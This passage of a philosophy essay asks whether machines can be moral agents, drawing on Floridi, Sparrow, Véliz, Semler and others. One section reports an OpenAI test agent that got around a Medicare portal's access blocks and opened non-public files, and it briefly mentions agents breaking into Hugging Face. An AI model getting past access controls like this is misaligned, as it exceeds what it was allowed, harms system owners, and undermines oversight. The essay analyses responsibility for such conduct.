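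Pereboom denies one particular kind of responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains, responsibility in the basic desert sense requires a power or ability that would justify certain judgements, attitudes or treatment as deserved, on purely backward-looking grounds. A cruel man who was responsible in this sense would deserve blame because of what he did, even if blaming him made nobody safer, reconciled him with nobody and didn't improve him. Combined with the objector's first premise, scepticism about basic desert has a startling result:

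1. A thing is a moral agent only if it is, in principle, open to praise and blame that it would deserve in the basic sense.
2. No human being is open to praise and blame of that kind.
3. Therefore no human being is a moral agent.

If the sceptic is right that nobody can ever deserve blame, the premise implies that nobody has ever done wrong. Requiring only that moral agents be open to blame "in principle" doesn't avoid this result. Sleepers and people at gunpoint still count as moral agents under that wording because they could deserve blame in other circumstances, but the sceptic says that nobody could deserve blame in any circumstances.

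The objector can reply that the sceptics are mistaken, and he may be right. But he put forward the first premise as a truth about what a moral agent is, and it would be strange if that depended on who is right about free will. A reader whom Pereboom convinces usually still thinks torture is wrong. She concludes that torturers don't deserve to suffer for it, and she doesn't seem to be contradicting herself. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom reject certain backward-looking parts of the practice of holding people responsible but keep parts that aim at reconciliation and at the "moral formation of wrongdoers", an aim that makes sense only if people can do wrong.

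A more stubborn objector might accept the conclusion and say that if nobody could have acted otherwise, then nobody ought to have, so nobody did wrong. This position is consistent, but it doesn't give him the feature he wanted, one that H has and W lacks, because on this view neither is a moral agent.

### A demand for reasons

He would do better to weaken the premise. Someone who agrees with Pereboom can still ask a nurse why she mocked a patient, tell her that her reasons were bad, and ask her to apologise and behave differently, all without thinking that she deserves to suffer. Shoemaker calls being open to such demands "answerability", and it suits the aims that Caruso and Pereboom want to keep. If the first premise requires only answerability, human beings can be moral agents whatever the truth about desert. Oedipus and the four-year-old who pulls the cat's tail meet this requirement,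 but the baby and the rescue dog don't.

The more the objector weakens the first premise to save it, the harder the second becomes to defend. He now has to show that no artificial agent can answer for what it does. This is easy enough to show for W, since nothing in Floridi's description suggests that anyone could ask W a question.

Other machines are harder to dismiss. Behdadi and Munthe discuss a machine from Anderson and Anderson's work that would justify its actions by citing an acceptable ethical principle. Suppose a machine on the ward gives a woman a painkiller and, when her son complains, replies that relieving her pain mattered more than a small risk of side effects. The machine seems to have met a demand for reasons. Chatbots already produce fluent justifications of this kind on almost any subject.

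But answering for something takes more than giving a justification. A press officer can give excellent reasons for a decision she had no part in. She isn't answering for it, because either nobody acted on those reasons or someone else did. A program that composes a plausible defence after the event is in much the same position. To answer for its conduct, it has to give the reasons that produced that conduct.

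Criticism must also be able to change an agent's conduct by getting it to recognize reasons. Suppose the son points out that his mother had refused the drug. A machine that could answer for its conduct would see that her refusal was a reason not to give it, and would treat other patients' refusals the same way from then on. W, by contrast, revises its procedures when treatments fail. This treatment may have worked very well, so the son's criticism might not lead W to revise anything.

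These conditions are demanding, but they don't involve desert, and they don't obviously exclude everything artificial. A machine that was "conversable" in Pettit's sense, which List thinks is conceptually possible, would probably meet them. An objector who relies on answerability therefore still has a good case against counting email filters and hospital thermostats as moral agents, but can no longer be confident that no machine could ever be one.

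### The version that survives

Even the weakened premise seems too strong for the Chilean dog, which can't answer a demand for reasons and yet may have done something good for a moral reason. The way to deal with this is to restrict the premise to wrongdoing, in the sense of failing to do what one is obliged to do:

*A thing can do wrong only if, with its present capacities, it can answer for at least some of its conduct. It must be able to understand a demand for reasons, give the reasons on which it acted, and change what it does because it sees that they were bad.*

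There is an argument for the premise in this form. To say that the nurse did wrong is to say that she ought not to have mocked the patient, and this "ought" applies to her as someone who could have taken account of it. When an engineer says that a heater ought to come on at eighteen degrees, he is describing how a working heater behaves, and if it stays cold, he is the one obliged to do something about it. An obligation on the heater itself would be an obligation in name only, because the heater could never treat anything as a reason.

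Floridi could still reply that the argument concerns how people evaluate agents, while he wants only to identify the source of an evil, which is what he means by accountability. But then he has to explain why being that source makes something a moral agent and not just a cause of harm. His three examples don't show this, because we can explain what parents do, the dog's usefulness and the horror of Oedipus's story without supposing that something nobody could ever hold responsible has done wrong.

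The objector also has to make concessions. He can't say that only moral agents act well, since Grace may have acted well. He can't require that a wrongdoer deserve blame in the basic sense, because if the sceptics are right that nobody does, there would be no wrongdoers. And he loses most of the support he hoped to get from Hakli and Mäkelä's argument from design. The robot that switched off the ventilator may not deserve blame, because of the desire its makers gave it. But if it can explain why it acted, and can recognise good objections and act on them in other matters, it meets the condition for being able to do wrong. To exclude it, the objector would have to show that it can't really answer for anything, which doesn't follow from its having been designed.

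## Accountability without responsibility: a kind of moral agency or only causation?

Even if only something that can answer for its conduct can do wrong, people may still need a word for a machine that does serious harm and can't answer for it. Floridi uses "accountable" for the source of a moral good or evil, whether or not anyone could blame it. If W killed the patient, W is accountable for her death in this sense.

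An objector will say that accountability without responsibility is just another name for causation. Floridi thinks it is more than causation, because people can evaluate accountable agents as good or bad and do something about the bad ones.

### Grading a mail filter

Floridi grades agents with a threshold function. The function takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a limit, which he calls the tolerance. If *T* is the function and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the observables, the agent is morally good when

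*T*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ tolerance

at every moment, and evil in so far as its actions break that limit.

Suppose the user of an email filter can see which messages arrive and which get through. Let *T* be the percentage of messages the filter handles wrongly, either by letting junk in or by blocking something genuine, and let the tolerance be 1 per cent. The filter gets 12 of the first 1,000 messages wrong, so *T* is 1.2 and the filter is morally bad. An engineer adjusts it, and it gets 8 of the next 1,000 wrong, so *T* is now 0.8 and the filter is morally good. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders called a filter bad if it made any mistake at all. Floridi later thought a fixed percentage more realistic, because a filter keeps adapting.

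If the agent must stay within the limit at every moment, a filter that mishandles its very first message has already failed, because its error rate is then 100 per cent. To avoid this, people have to choose a window, such as the latest 1,000 messages, or ignore an initial period of learning. The percentage also treats all mistakes alike, though one of the 8 might be a hospital letter bringing forward an operation, while the 12 were all advertisements for shoes. A function could give that letter more weight, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Floridi accepts that human beings set the tolerance by ethical judgement, even where a formula does the rest. He thinks thresholds for human agents are usually only partly numerical and rest on some kind of consensus.

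### Grading a smoke alarm

A fire officer could grade a smoke alarm in the same way. She tests it 1,000 times, and it makes 12 errors, either staying silent in smoke or sounding without any. She replaces the sensor and the errors fall to 8. The arithmetic is the same and the stakes are higher, but nobody would call the original alarm morally bad. Floridi wouldn't either, because an ordinary alarm reacts to smoke but doesn't change state by itself or learn from experience, so it isn't an agent and can't be a moral agent.

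That is consistent, but the criteria for agency don't affect the grade, because *T* counts mistakes whether or not the thing that makes them can learn. The criteria only determine whether to call the result "moral". Floridi also draws the line for agency surprisingly close to the smoke alarm. One of his examples of an agent is SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when a structure vibrates in a way that may lead to fractures. Engineers can measure the change to learn that the structure needs maintenance. He counts the paint as an agent at a level of abstraction that includes the vibrations but not a model of how the paint works. Since a fractured bridge can kill people, his principle seems to make the paint a moral agent too.

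Systems that learn do need different treatment. A fire alarm that passes inspection should behave the same way until a part wears out. A spam filter that passed in March may fail in May because its user has been carelessly marking newsletters as junk, so someone has to keep checking it. This is a sound reason to separate adaptive systems from other causes of harm, but it concerns how closely people should watch them, and it would apply equally to a learning system that did nobody any good or harm.

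It isn't clear that the grade is a moral one, either. To give Menace moral significance, Floridi imagines a program like it playing the opponent in a commercial computer game. On his account, it behaves unethically if and only if it loses after a sufficient period of learning, because customers would win too easily and the game might fail on the market. Most people would call that a defective product. Or suppose a prison governor installs a filter to block prisoners' complaints to journalists, and it misses only 5 in 1,000. By the governor's measure, the filter is excellent. A critic can call it bad only by choosing a function that counts silenced prisoners, and the moral judgement lies in that choice.

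Floridi could answer that the same is true of people. A hospital may grade a surgeon by the share of her patients who die within a month, against a tolerance she didn't set. But if she exceeds it, she can tell the hospital that she takes patients other surgeons refuse, and the hospital may change the tolerance. Or she may realise from her grade that she has been careless. A filter can't contest its grade or understand that it has let anyone down.

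### Repair, quarantine and deletion

Floridi compares what people do about bad machines with what they do about bad people. For human beings, the responses range from mild social censure through isolation to capital punishment. For artificial agents, they start with monitoring and modification (which he also calls maintenance), then move to removal to a disconnected part of the network, and finally to deletion without backup. He notes that anti-virus programs already offer similar options when they find an infected file.

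Floridi also asks whether a professional code of ethics could apply to software. The 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had 24 imperatives, of which 16 were guidelines for ethical behaviour. He thinks all but one of the 16 make sense for artificial agents. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding, which he has doubts about, though he isn't sure it is reasonable to expect this of a human engineer either. He also compares moral grading to chess, where a single rating system can rank people and computers. The comparison helps his case, because a chess program's rating is real even if the program doesn't know it is playing. But everyone agrees that the rules of chess apply to any player, while the dispute here is about whether moral rules apply to a filter.

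Isolation can be imposed without condemnation, as when doctors isolate a patient with tuberculosis. When a court sends a thief to prison, it condemns what he did, and he can understand the judgement and appeal against it. Quarantining a machine is like isolating the patient, since the people who do it want only to stop the harm. The three measures also apply to a faulty fire alarm, which can be adjusted, disconnected or thrown away. So neither the grading nor the response to a bad grade distinguishes a moral agent from a piece of equipment.

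### Menace with its boxes open

Menace, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, is an agent for someone who watches a long series of games but not for someone who can see the beads. Suppose a hospital builds a large version to choose between two sedatives, with a box for each type of patient and a colour of bead for each drug. A technician in a back room adds or removes beads according to how the patients do. The machine draws the wrong bead and a woman dies. The ward staff have watched its choices improve for months, so at their level it is an agent and, by Floridi's principle, a moral agent, while at the technician's level it is a fixed routine for moving beads.

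Floridi can reply that whether the machine is a moral agent doesn't depend on who is observing it. A level of abstraction is a set of features, and the technician could adopt the ward's level by ignoring the beads. At that level it is true for everyone that the machine's choices change with experience, just as a table is solid at the level of everyday use and mostly empty space at the level of physics. This answers the charge that he makes moral agency a matter of opinion, but it doesn't settle which level the woman's family should use when they ask whether a moral agent killed her. If people rank levels by how well they explain, as Floridi allows, they should prefer the technician's level, because the beads explain the choices that the ward staff only observe.

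His preference for the level at which software's code is hidden oddly implies that a company could turn its product from a tool into a moral agent by keeping the code secret. If the code leaked, the product would become a tool again. Secrecy affects what outsiders can know about a product, but it is hard to see how it could affect whether the product does wrong.

The same reasoning also threatens the moral agency of human beings. A complete description of H's brain might show that every change in his habits came from updating stored connections, much as every change in Menace's play comes from updating its beads. Few people would conclude that H had never been a moral agent. If he remains one under that description, then either Menace remains one with its boxes open or H's moral agency rests on something else. The objector will suggest that it rests on his ability to answer for what he did,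 which he keeps however fully his brain is described.

Floridi could avoid this problem, but he would have to change his account of Menace. He remarks elsewhere that if a system's rules are part of its visible internal state, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. Menace's beads are its rules in visible form, so by this remark it could still count as adaptive, and therefore as an agent, when the boxes are open. But the class of moral agents might then include a collection of matchboxes whose every move we can see and explain, and fewer readers would readily accept that.

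### The people behind the machine

Floridi can accept Grodzinsky and colleagues' conclusion that the designer stays responsible even if a program can rewrite all its own rules. He can say that the program is the source of a death and that the designer is to blame for releasing it. He even calls the creators of artificial agents "divinely" responsible for them. But he also recommends dealing directly with a bad agent instead of looking for its creator, because he thinks the notion of a creator may not be well defined. Teams write software, managers' decisions can matter as much as programmers' do, components may come from uncertain sources, and some programs write other programs. These facts explain why it can be hard to find the people at fault, but they don't show that the machine has taken over any of their duties.

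Johnson would reject Floridi's comparison between altering a harmful machine and building higher banks along a river. She agrees that a computer, once people have put it to use, behaves from necessity, as a river does. But unlike a river, a computer is something people made and deployed on purpose, so she wants moral evaluation to cover the designer and the user as well as the artefact. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, likewise objected to separating computer systems from the people who make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists practical questions that remain open if we call a machine an independent moral agent: who has to deal with it when it malfunctions, who should make amends for the harm, and who must account for the conditions under which it was allowed to operate.

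The second of these is a real difficulty for Floridi's scheme. Suppose the filter blocked the hospital's letter and its owner missed his operation. An engineer can modify, isolate or delete the filter, but none of this compensates the owner, and the filter has nothing to pay him with. Floridi can reply that calling the filter accountable doesn't stop anyone from suing the company that sold it. That is logically true, but Johnson worries about where people will direct their attention, and only evidence about how they behave could settle that.

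### Moral factors instead of moral agents

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) judges concepts by whether they draw attention to something important without obscuring something else. He grants that calling artefacts moral agents draws attention to how much they influence conduct, as when a car flashes a warning until the driver fastens her seat belt. But he thinks it obscures the fact that people can reason with a moral agent. They can argue with a reckless driver, but they can only build, redesign or remove a speed bump.

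He therefore uses the term "moral factors" for the parts of a network that affect moral outcomes. A factor may be positive or negative by the standard of some moral principle, and it may be intentional or accidental. If the principle is that people should drive safely, a speed bump is a positive, intentional factor, and a pothole that happens to slow the traffic is a positive, accidental one. Oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is a negative, intentional factor. The filter that blocks the hospital's letter is a negative, accidental one. These terms keep the makers in the analysis, because deciding whether a factor is intentional requires asking what the people behind it meant to do.

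A defender of Floridi could object that the term "moral factor" is too broad. Brey applies it to human beings too, so the nurse, the filter and the pothole all count as moral factors, although a hospital needs to know which of them may behave differently next month. But Brey could easily make adaptive factors a subcategory. He already suggests "quasi-moral agent" for machines that can deliberate about moral questions but can't be morally responsible, though the filter doesn't fit that description.

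Brey rejects Floridi and Sanders's redefinition because people have traditionally identified moral agency strongly with moral responsibility. This reason is rather weak, since Floridi and Sanders know about the tradition and think it is mistaken. A stronger reason is that someone who already knows that the filter is a negative factor that keeps changing would do nothing different if she learned that it was also a bad moral agent.

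### The responsibility gap

Floridi's account looks more attractive where there may be nobody to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a "responsibility gap" was growing. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for computer technologies as the technologies grow more complex and people can control them or intervene less directly.

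The gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to say who is responsible for what. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in late 2018 and early 2019, investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, the company's culture and a lack of training. There may have been plenty of blame, but it was difficult to divide. In a true responsibility gap, nobody is to blame. Suppose W's makers tested it thoroughly and the hospital supervised it properly, but over thousands of successful treatments it picked up a habit that nobody could have foreseen and that killed one patient.

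Calling W a moral agent doesn't fill this gap. The family want to know whom they may blame, and Floridi names W as the source of the harm but holds that nobody may blame it. He claims a different advantage, that people will feel less pressure to find a human culprit and so be less likely to assign responsibility "at any cost". That danger is real, since people could easily blame the nurse who happened to be on duty. But admitting that nobody was at fault protects her, and people can admit this without calling the cause a moral agent, as they do when lightning kills a golfer.

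The label could also make people see a responsibility gap where there isn't one. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that such gaps are rarer than many ethicists think. He points out that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse the user. If a man chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that he can neither predict nor control it, it makes sense to hold him to account for the harm. A machine would threaten human responsibility only if it were an autonomous agent in some substantial sense. Nyholm accepts that automated cars and weapons are fairly sophisticated agents, but he thinks they act in partnership with the people who start, supervise and manage them. To find out who is responsible, he would ask who has authority within the partnership, much as one would with a team and its leader.

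He compares two crashes from 2016. In February a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California, injuring nobody, and the company said it bore "some responsibility". In May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve the technology, though only Google accepted any blame. A company's promise to repair a machine therefore shows where it thinks the fault in the machine lay, but not who should answer for it.

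### A breach of a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent, a program that can carry out a task on the internet by itself. While looking for information about public spending on medicine, the agent tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked access to some of the information, but the agent found a way around the blocks and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed data that included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

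The source was easy to find once OpenAI had reviewed its records. The company said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like". It is less clear whether the model was an agent by Floridi's criteria, for the same reason as with Menace. Someone watching its attempts would have seen it change its approach after a refusal, which looks like adaptation. If the model wasn't being trained at the time, an engineer could describe the same behaviour as fixed rules applied to a growing record of events. The Australian government did not have to choose between these descriptions to know where the intrusion came from.

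The repairs went well beyond the agent. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company added precautions to its training environments and began to monitor models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, took the portal offline on 15 September and set up a team to deal with weaknesses in its code. Floridi's three forms of censure apply only to the agent. If OpenAI had deleted the agent without a backup and nobody had done anything else, the portal would have been just as vulnerable to the next intruder.

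Blame fell on OpenAI. It had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." Asked about the delay, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that it is better to give notice with only partial information. KBC adds that by then OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

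Kwon gave the company's reasons, conceded that they weren't good enough and described what it now did differently, which is what answering for something requires. The committee had no use for such answers from the agent. The agent might well have produced a fluent apology, but it had no part in the decision to wait.

There is no responsibility gap over the delay. However unpredictable the agent was, people at OpenAI had known about the breach for at least four weeks when they told the agency. Blame for the breach itself is harder to judge, because it depends on what the company's staff had reason to expect in June. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and Nyholm's remark about dangerous devices applies to a company that gives such a system access to the internet. But the breach came before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which made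 the danger obvious to everyone.

OpenAI still faced public scrutiny after the Australian government used the phrase "rogue AI agent", which Johnson might have feared would draw attention away from the company. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes Albanese expressing his disappointment with the company, and the parliamentary committee questioned one of its executives in public. But OpenAI is famous and the victim was a national government. A patient harmed by a small supplier's software might find it much harder to get anyone to answer for it.

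### Failing to prevent harm

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to notify the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator.

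It is still unclear whether anyone broke existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law. It also reports that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't by itself rule one out. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded. He was evidently comparing the computer to a gun, and his point is close to Nyholm's.

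The review also recommended that officials consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, a developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to identify the model as the source of the harm and then show that the developer was at fault. The offence would separate the source of the harm from the party to blame, as Floridi recommends. But it wouldn't require anyone to regard the model as a moral agent, just as a court could try an engineer for neglecting a dam without regarding the dam as one.

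If the company had taken every reasonable measure and the model did harm anyway, nobody would be guilty of this offence. The responsibility gap would remain, though a court might still hold the company liable and make it pay compensation.

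## Second premise: does blame require consciousness or the capacity to suffer?

If OpenAI's agent had apologised to the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, few people would have believed that it felt sorry. Many would say that blaming the agent is absurd for that reason. Several philosophers have developed this reaction into arguments for the objection's second premise, that no artificial agent is open to praise and blame.

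They think machines lack phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. Having and using information is different from both. A car's computer may detect low oil pressure and slow the engine, but it presumably feels no pain. Semler agrees that a moral agent's mental states must be available to its memory and reasoning, but denies that the agent has to feel anything.

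People who say that nobody can blame a machine because it feels nothing may mean that it can't suffer a punishment, that it can't feel shame when blamed, or that it can't understand why hurting people is wrong. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, she might think that locking up an unfeeling robot doesn't punish it, but that the robot knew it was doing wrong.

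### Punishing a robot soldier

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who is responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. He thinks that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it into battle. That leaves the machine, and he argues against blaming it in roughly four steps:

1. A thing is morally responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing or rewarding it for what it does.
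2. Nothing we do to a thing is a punishment unless the thing suffers as a result.
3. No machine that exists or is on the drawing board can suffer.
4. Therefore no such machine is morally responsible.

Sparrow grants that people could do things to a robot that look like punishment. The army could dock its wages, if it earned any, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. This might satisfy people's desire for revenge, but Sparrow doesn't think it would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. For it to count as punishment, people who later found out that another weapon had fired the missile would have to feel that they had done the robot a serious wrong and owed it recompense.

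Sparrow acknowledges that the second step is an assumption. Someone could hold instead that punishment consists in imposing a loss. A swindler who finds to his surprise that he likes prison has still served his sentence. Courts also fine companies, although Sparrow could reply that only the people who own them or work for them feel the fine. Véliz makes the related claim that losing one's freedom can be a punishment only for a being that values freedom. This fits the swindler's case better, because he presumably did value his freedom. But valuing something may not be the same as having feelings about it, so Véliz's version needs a further argument that an unfeeling thing can't value anything.

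People can also blame someone without thinking that anyone should punish them. A woman may blame her brother for forgetting their mother's birthday, say nothing about it and wish him no harm. Sparrow holds that whoever is fit to be blamed is therefore fit to be punished, which is plausible for war crimes but much less plausible for a forgotten birthday. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley considers Sparrow's version of the objection from punishment the most fully developed, but there may be reasons to punish a machine even if it can't suffer.

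Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests that suffering isn't the whole explanation. A young child with a rifle can suffer, but Sparrow thinks punishing him would be inappropriate because he doesn't fully understand what he is doing or how the punishment relates to it. If a lack of understanding exempts the child, it also exempts the robot, whether or not the robot can feel pain.

### Pride, shame and guilt

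An objector can avoid these difficulties by making the claim about blame itself. Himma thinks it irrational to praise or censure anything that isn't conscious, however sophisticated its computing. An objector can build the second premise from his reasons:

1. Praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.
2. Only conscious beings can experience such states.
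3. No artificial agent is conscious.
4. Therefore praise and censure are not rational responses to any artificial agent.

Bernáth (2021) offers some support for the first step in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* He regards blame as a hostile attitude and as a mild punishment, or something close to one. At the least, he thinks, the person who blames would prefer the wrongdoer to feel remorse. Suppose a man blames a friend for betraying a confidence. She agrees that he has good reason to be angry and that she should have acted differently, and she says she will do better, but she tells him she feels nothing at all. Bernáth thinks the man would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since he could just have told her why the act was unacceptable. If she had done something evil, Bernáth thinks, the man would stay angry and want her to feel worse.

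This is a good description of how angry people feel, but the friend still seems to deserve the blame. She betrayed him, knows it was wrong, and recognizes that he has reason to be angry. He doesn't get the remorse he hoped for, but people often don't, and they don't usually conclude that the offender was never to blame. Bernáth could answer that the friend is open to blame in principle, because she is a human being who might have felt guilty on another day. The example would then have to concern something that could never feel guilt.

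Semler gives the example of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works and behaves exactly as a human does but has no experiences. The zombie has harmed someone. It knows that this was wrong, can give its reasons and explain what was wrong with them, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler doesn't see why its inability to feel what the victim feels should stop us from holding it responsible. She concedes that some praise would be out of place for an unfeeling agent, such as praise meant to make it happy, but she thinks it would still deserve credit for helping a stranger because that was right.

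Himma and Semler disagree partly because they have different responses in mind. Resentment and sanctions, which go with accountability in Shoemaker's sense, may well lose much of their point if nothing can hurt the agent. But Semler's zombie could still be answerable for what it did. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), defend machine blame in the attributability sense. They argue that the behaviour of AI systems can show good or ill will, relying on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's desire-based theory of praise and blame.

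Véliz argues that algorithms can't have good or ill will because they aren't sentient. Strawson's followers may agree and compare a machine's indifference to that of a falling rock, which can't care about anything. Semler accepts that her own argument won't convince those who think responsibility depends on emotion. Others will ask why something that can want a stranger to be safe, and act on that desire, would also need feelings to be responsible.

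Feelings could also matter to moral life without being necessary for blame. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that humans should make certain decisions even if unconscious moral agents could make them. Such agents would differ from us in moral status and feeling, and she thinks these differences affect relationships and responsibility. For example, a convicted man might reasonably object to being sentenced by something that could never fear prison, even if he agreed that it understood the law and could be at fault.

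### The Extension Argument

Some defenders of machine responsibility try to show that consciousness is irrelevant even for human beings. Bernáth finds their most complete case in the work of Daniel Dennett and the legal philosopher Jaap Hage, and calls it the Extension Argument:

1. Highly developed unconscious machines and adult human beings don't differ in any metaphysical respect that matters to responsibility.
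2. If so, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by the overall consequences of doing it.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, that kind of being is responsible.
5. Therefore it could turn out that unconscious machines are responsible.

Hage supports the first step by saying that physical events have physical causes, so experiences cannot influence what anyone does. If a murderer's experience of hatred did not move his arm, it is hard to see why lacking such experiences should excuse a machine from blame.

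Bernáth replies that the same reasoning would show that experiences don't exist, because physics gives no more evidence for them than for their effects. Hage could say that we know about experiences from our own case. But when a man hits his finger with a hammer, it is also obvious to him that the pain makes him pull back his hand. And if Hage denied that anyone feels anything, he would find it hard to explain why some consequences are better than others, since there would be no suffering or happiness.

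The fourth step is even weaker, because people find out who was responsible for a fire by asking what happened before it started, not what good would come of blaming somebody. Bernáth also doubts the third step, because holding machines responsible would change moral life so much that nobody could confidently estimate the effects.

These criticisms seem right, but they rebut only one argument that blame doesn't require consciousness. Semler agrees that feelings guide and motivate human beings, but argues that something else could do the same in another kind of agent. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on consciousness having no effects.

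Bernáth suggests that defenders of machine responsibility should follow Strawson instead and say that machines would be responsible if people spontaneously came to blame them. He suspects this may not help, because seeing something as responsible may involve seeing it as conscious. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* reports psychological experiments that count against that suspicion, since participants held AI systems responsible without thinking they were conscious. But this doesn't make the Strawsonian strategy work, because a whole community can blame the wrong thing, as medieval courts did when they tried animals.

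### Moral zombies

The claim about understanding does the most for the objector, because most people agree that something that understands nothing about right and wrong isn't open to blame. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which would give to charity, betray their friends and save lives just as people do, but without joy, pain, guilt or sympathy. She thinks existing algorithms are like them in a limited way. They affect who gets a job and who goes to jail, but feel nothing about it. They can do harm, but so can a hurricane, and she argues that neither algorithms nor zombies could be moral agents:

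1. A thing is morally responsible only if it can act for moral reasons.
2. It can act for moral reasons only if it understands, and cares about, what its actions do to others.
3. It can understand and care about this only if it can feel pleasure and pain itself.
4. Algorithms can feel neither.
5. Therefore algorithms are not morally responsible.

Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry a man's heavy shopping, his struggle with the bags is an instruction to the robot, not a reason. An unfeeling machine could have a list of "values", perhaps with numerical weights, but none would matter to it.

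Véliz accepts that people can understand pains they have never had, as when a man sympathises with a woman in labour, but she thinks they must know what some pain and pleasure are like. She also follows Hume, who argued that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that passions must provide the motivation. The third step therefore combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about motivation.

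### Knowing about pain without feeling it

Semler answers the claim about knowledge by distinguishing two ways of thinking about pain. One draws on what it is like to feel pain. The other is how people normally think about somebody else's pain, and she argues that an unfeeling agent could think about pain this way. It could know that pain changes how people behave, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Its understanding would be incomplete, but nobody's grasp of a concept is complete, and she thinks the agent would understand enough to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

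She adds that people constantly make moral judgements about experiences they can't share. Nobody knows what it's like to be an octopus, but people can understand that it is wrong to make one suffer. People also can't learn what severe depression is like from ordinary sadness, and a woman who thinks she can may deserve criticism from a depressed friend.

The examples help less than they seem to, because everyone who worries about octopuses has felt pain. Véliz requires only some experience of pain and pleasure, which people might use to imagine, however imperfectly, experiences they haven't had. Semler admits that no human example could settle the matter, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and says her claim is partly speculative. She also argues that Véliz has to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt a little pain should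 help anyone understand the rest of morality.

The second demand is hard to meet. A nurse who secretly reads a patient's diary wrongs him even if he never finds out and never suffers for it. To understand why this is wrong, she has to understand privacy and trust, and it is unclear how having felt physical pain would help her do that.

Semler can agree with Hume that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone, but she denies that desires have to be feelings. On one popular account, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. Someone who wants a pen to write on a whiteboard usually picks one up without feeling any longing. Similarly, an unfeeling agent could want a stranger to be safe, believe that a warning would save him, and shout. It might have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

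But Semler requires much more than desires. A moral agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decision in response. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slower one that will hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it against the quick route, and be able to take the slower one because of it. To understand morality as well, he should be able to follow an explanation of why the quick route is wrong, put it in his own words, and apply it to similar cases.

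Himma's list of what it takes to know right from wrong is similar. It includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying the principle to clear cases. Himma notes that nothing on the list mentions consciousness, but he thinks it reasonable to suppose that all of it presupposes consciousness. If a machine without consciousness passed every test for these abilities, he would have to say that it only appeared to have them, and he would need to explain what was missing.

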